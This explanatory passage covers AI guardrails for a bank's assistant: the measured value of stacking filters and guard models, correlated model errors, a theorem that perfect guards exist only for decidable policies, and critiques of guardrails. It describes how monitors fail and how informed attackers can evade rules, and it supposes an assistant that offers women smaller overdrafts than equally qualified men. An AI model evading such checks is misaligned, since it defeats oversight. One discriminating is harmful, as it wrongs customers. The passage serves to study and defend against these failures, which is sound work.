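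A guardrail's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it would add to other guardrails. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses, but they caught no violations that a group of three language models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of those violations, even though it missed 86% of all violations when used by itself.

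These results favour the bank's plan to check transfers with program code and use a guard model for advice and fraud. But the rules' developers had adjusted them using many of the same cases, and the rules missed 53% on a set from a different field. The test also had no attacker who adapted to the safeguards. Someone who knew the rules could avoid them and then concentrate on the language model.

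*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses why language models make similar mistakes and cites an experiment in which twelve models tended to fail on the same programming tests. A majority vote among five gave less than half the benefit it would have given if their errors were independent. Buying guard models from two companies may therefore add less protection than the bank expects. Staff can also repeat the models' errors, because people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. If an employee sees the label "no fraud found" before reviewing a transfer, the review is no longer independent.

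Using two guardrails can also reduce wrongful blocks if the bank blocks only messages that both flag. The table shows results for the same million messages, assuming that two guard models make independent errors and that each catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted messages.

| When the bank blocks a message | Violations caught | Violations missed | Wrongful blocks | Precision |
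|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard model flags it, with no second check | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Either guard model flags it | 998 | 2 | 19,880 | 5% |
| Both guard models flag it | 902 | 98 | 100 | 90% |

Requiring both guard models to agree before blocking suits rules where wrongful blocks do more harm than misses, while letting either model block suits the laboratory. Both arrangements would perform worse than in the table if the two models made the same mistakes.

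### Why some policies have no perfect guard

More layers and better training reduce errors, but for some policies no engineering can remove them all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves when a perfect guard is possible.

In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict of "block" or "pass". A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether the policy forbids any given text.

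Their main theorem is that if a language model can produce every finite text, a perfect guard exists only when the policy is decidable. One direction is easy, because a guard can simply run the algorithm on each output. The proof of the other direction starts by supposing that a perfect guard exists:

1. Take any text. The guard needs a prompt as well, so find one that can lead the model to produce this text. To do so, run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text.
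2. Give the guard that prompt and the text. The guard is perfect, so its verdict is correct.
3. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that gives the right answer for any text. The policy is therefore decidable.

If no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a policy has been violated, no guard can enforce that policy perfectly, even if the guard is a language model, no matter how capable.

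The guard must also make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could list the misclassified texts and reverse the guard's verdict on each. The corrected program would then classify every text correctly under the policy, which is impossible. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

A program can enforce a ban on certain phrases by searching for them, but a ban on programs that would ever carry out a harmful action is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether a program violates it. Such an algorithm would also reveal whether any harmless program ever finishes, because a programmer could add a harmful action that runs only after the program finishes and check whether the algorithm flags the result. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Amer and colleagues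 show that a policy forbidding every false statement of arithmetic and no true one is also undecidable.

The bank's ban on investment advice is too imprecise for the theorem to apply. The bank could make it precise by forbidding every answer that a certain guard model scores above 0.70. That policy is decidable, and the guard model would enforce it perfectly by definition, but the policy would include all the model's mistakes about what counts as investment advice.

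### What the theorem still allows

The theorem does not apply to a model whose answers have a maximum length. Such a model has a finite number of possible answers, so in principle a table could list the correct verdict for each. But the table could be far too large to build, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. The proof by Amer and colleagues does not establish whether a perfect guard for a particular system would need resources on this scale.

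A guard can make infinitely many errors and still have a low error rate. Suppose a finite list covers 99.9% of the assistant's answers in ordinary use, with every answer on it correctly labelled. A guard could pass the permitted answers on the list and block everything else. Whatever the policy, it would never miss a violation and would wrongly block at most 0.1% of answers. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for a guard's average error.

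A low average still offers limited protection against attackers, who look for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound:

average loss per use ≥ a × s × L

Here a is the share of uses that come from an attacker, s is the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guard, and L is the least that a success would cost. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 20% of those attempts succeed, and each success costs at least €50,000, the average loss is at least €1 per use. Over a million uses, the bank would lose at least €1 million on average, even if the guard rarely made a mistake with ordinary customers.

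Exact enforcement is more likely to be possible for actions. Amer and colleagues prove a similar theorem for monitors, which check a program's actions while it runs. A perfect monitor exists only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, the monitor can compare each action with the list before it happens, without having to predict what the program will do.

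Under the bank's rule on large transfers, the payment system can hold a transfer of €1,500 to a new recipient when a program requests it, provided that every transfer passes through the check. The system does not have to predict from the program's code whether it will ever send such a transfer, which no algorithm can do for every program. This advantage disappears when the forbidden action is delivering a certain kind of text, because the monitor then has to determine whether the text is of that kind.

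Blocking more content can also cause harm. A fraud filter that blocks every description of a scam would also block the warning that might have stopped a customer from being scammed. Amer and colleagues argue that anyone who promises safety should count the harm from withheld answers as well as from permitted ones.

They recommend that policies defined by meaning or effect state an acceptable error rate instead of promising that something will never happen. The policy should name the kind of use and the kind of attacker to which the rate applies, and who reviews the errors. The bank could replace "The assistant never gives investment advice" with this:

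> In ordinary use, at most 1 answer in 10,000 contains personal investment advice, and the guardrail blocks at most 1 permitted answer in 200. Professional testers who know how the guardrail works obtain such advice in at most 5% of attempts. The head of customer services reviews every reported error.

The bank can test such a promise, but rare errors require a large sample. To be 95% confident that the rate of investment advice is below 1 in 10,000, it would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen answers and find no violations.

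### Are guardrails a risk-management strategy?

Burt and colleagues argue that guardrails are "not a comprehensive risk management strategy". In their account, engineers working under time pressure add general filters to a powerful model because filters are quick to install, and the company then treats them as its main protection instead of a backup.

A filter that checks one answer at a time can miss discrimination. Suppose a bank's AI assistant offers a larger overdraft to half the men who ask but only a third of equally qualified women. Each answer is polite and contains no forbidden words, so the filter would find nothing wrong. The bank would discover the difference only by comparing many decisions.

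Burt and colleagues also warn against relying on red teaming, which shows how a system responds to malicious users but can miss problems in the ordinary conversations that make up most of its use. They recommend broader testing and continuous monitoring. Their employer, Luminos.AI, has a commercial interest in persuading companies that filters are not enough, and their article gives no measurements of how often guardrails fail.

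The conclusion is still right, but it is a stronger objection to companies that rely only on guardrails than to guardrails themselves. The description fits inexpensive, general filters better than it fits checks of answers against a company's own documents or coded limits on transfers. Testing and monitoring cannot replace these checks. An audit might later reveal that the assistant has been sending money to swindlers, but only a check that runs before each transfer can stop the payment.
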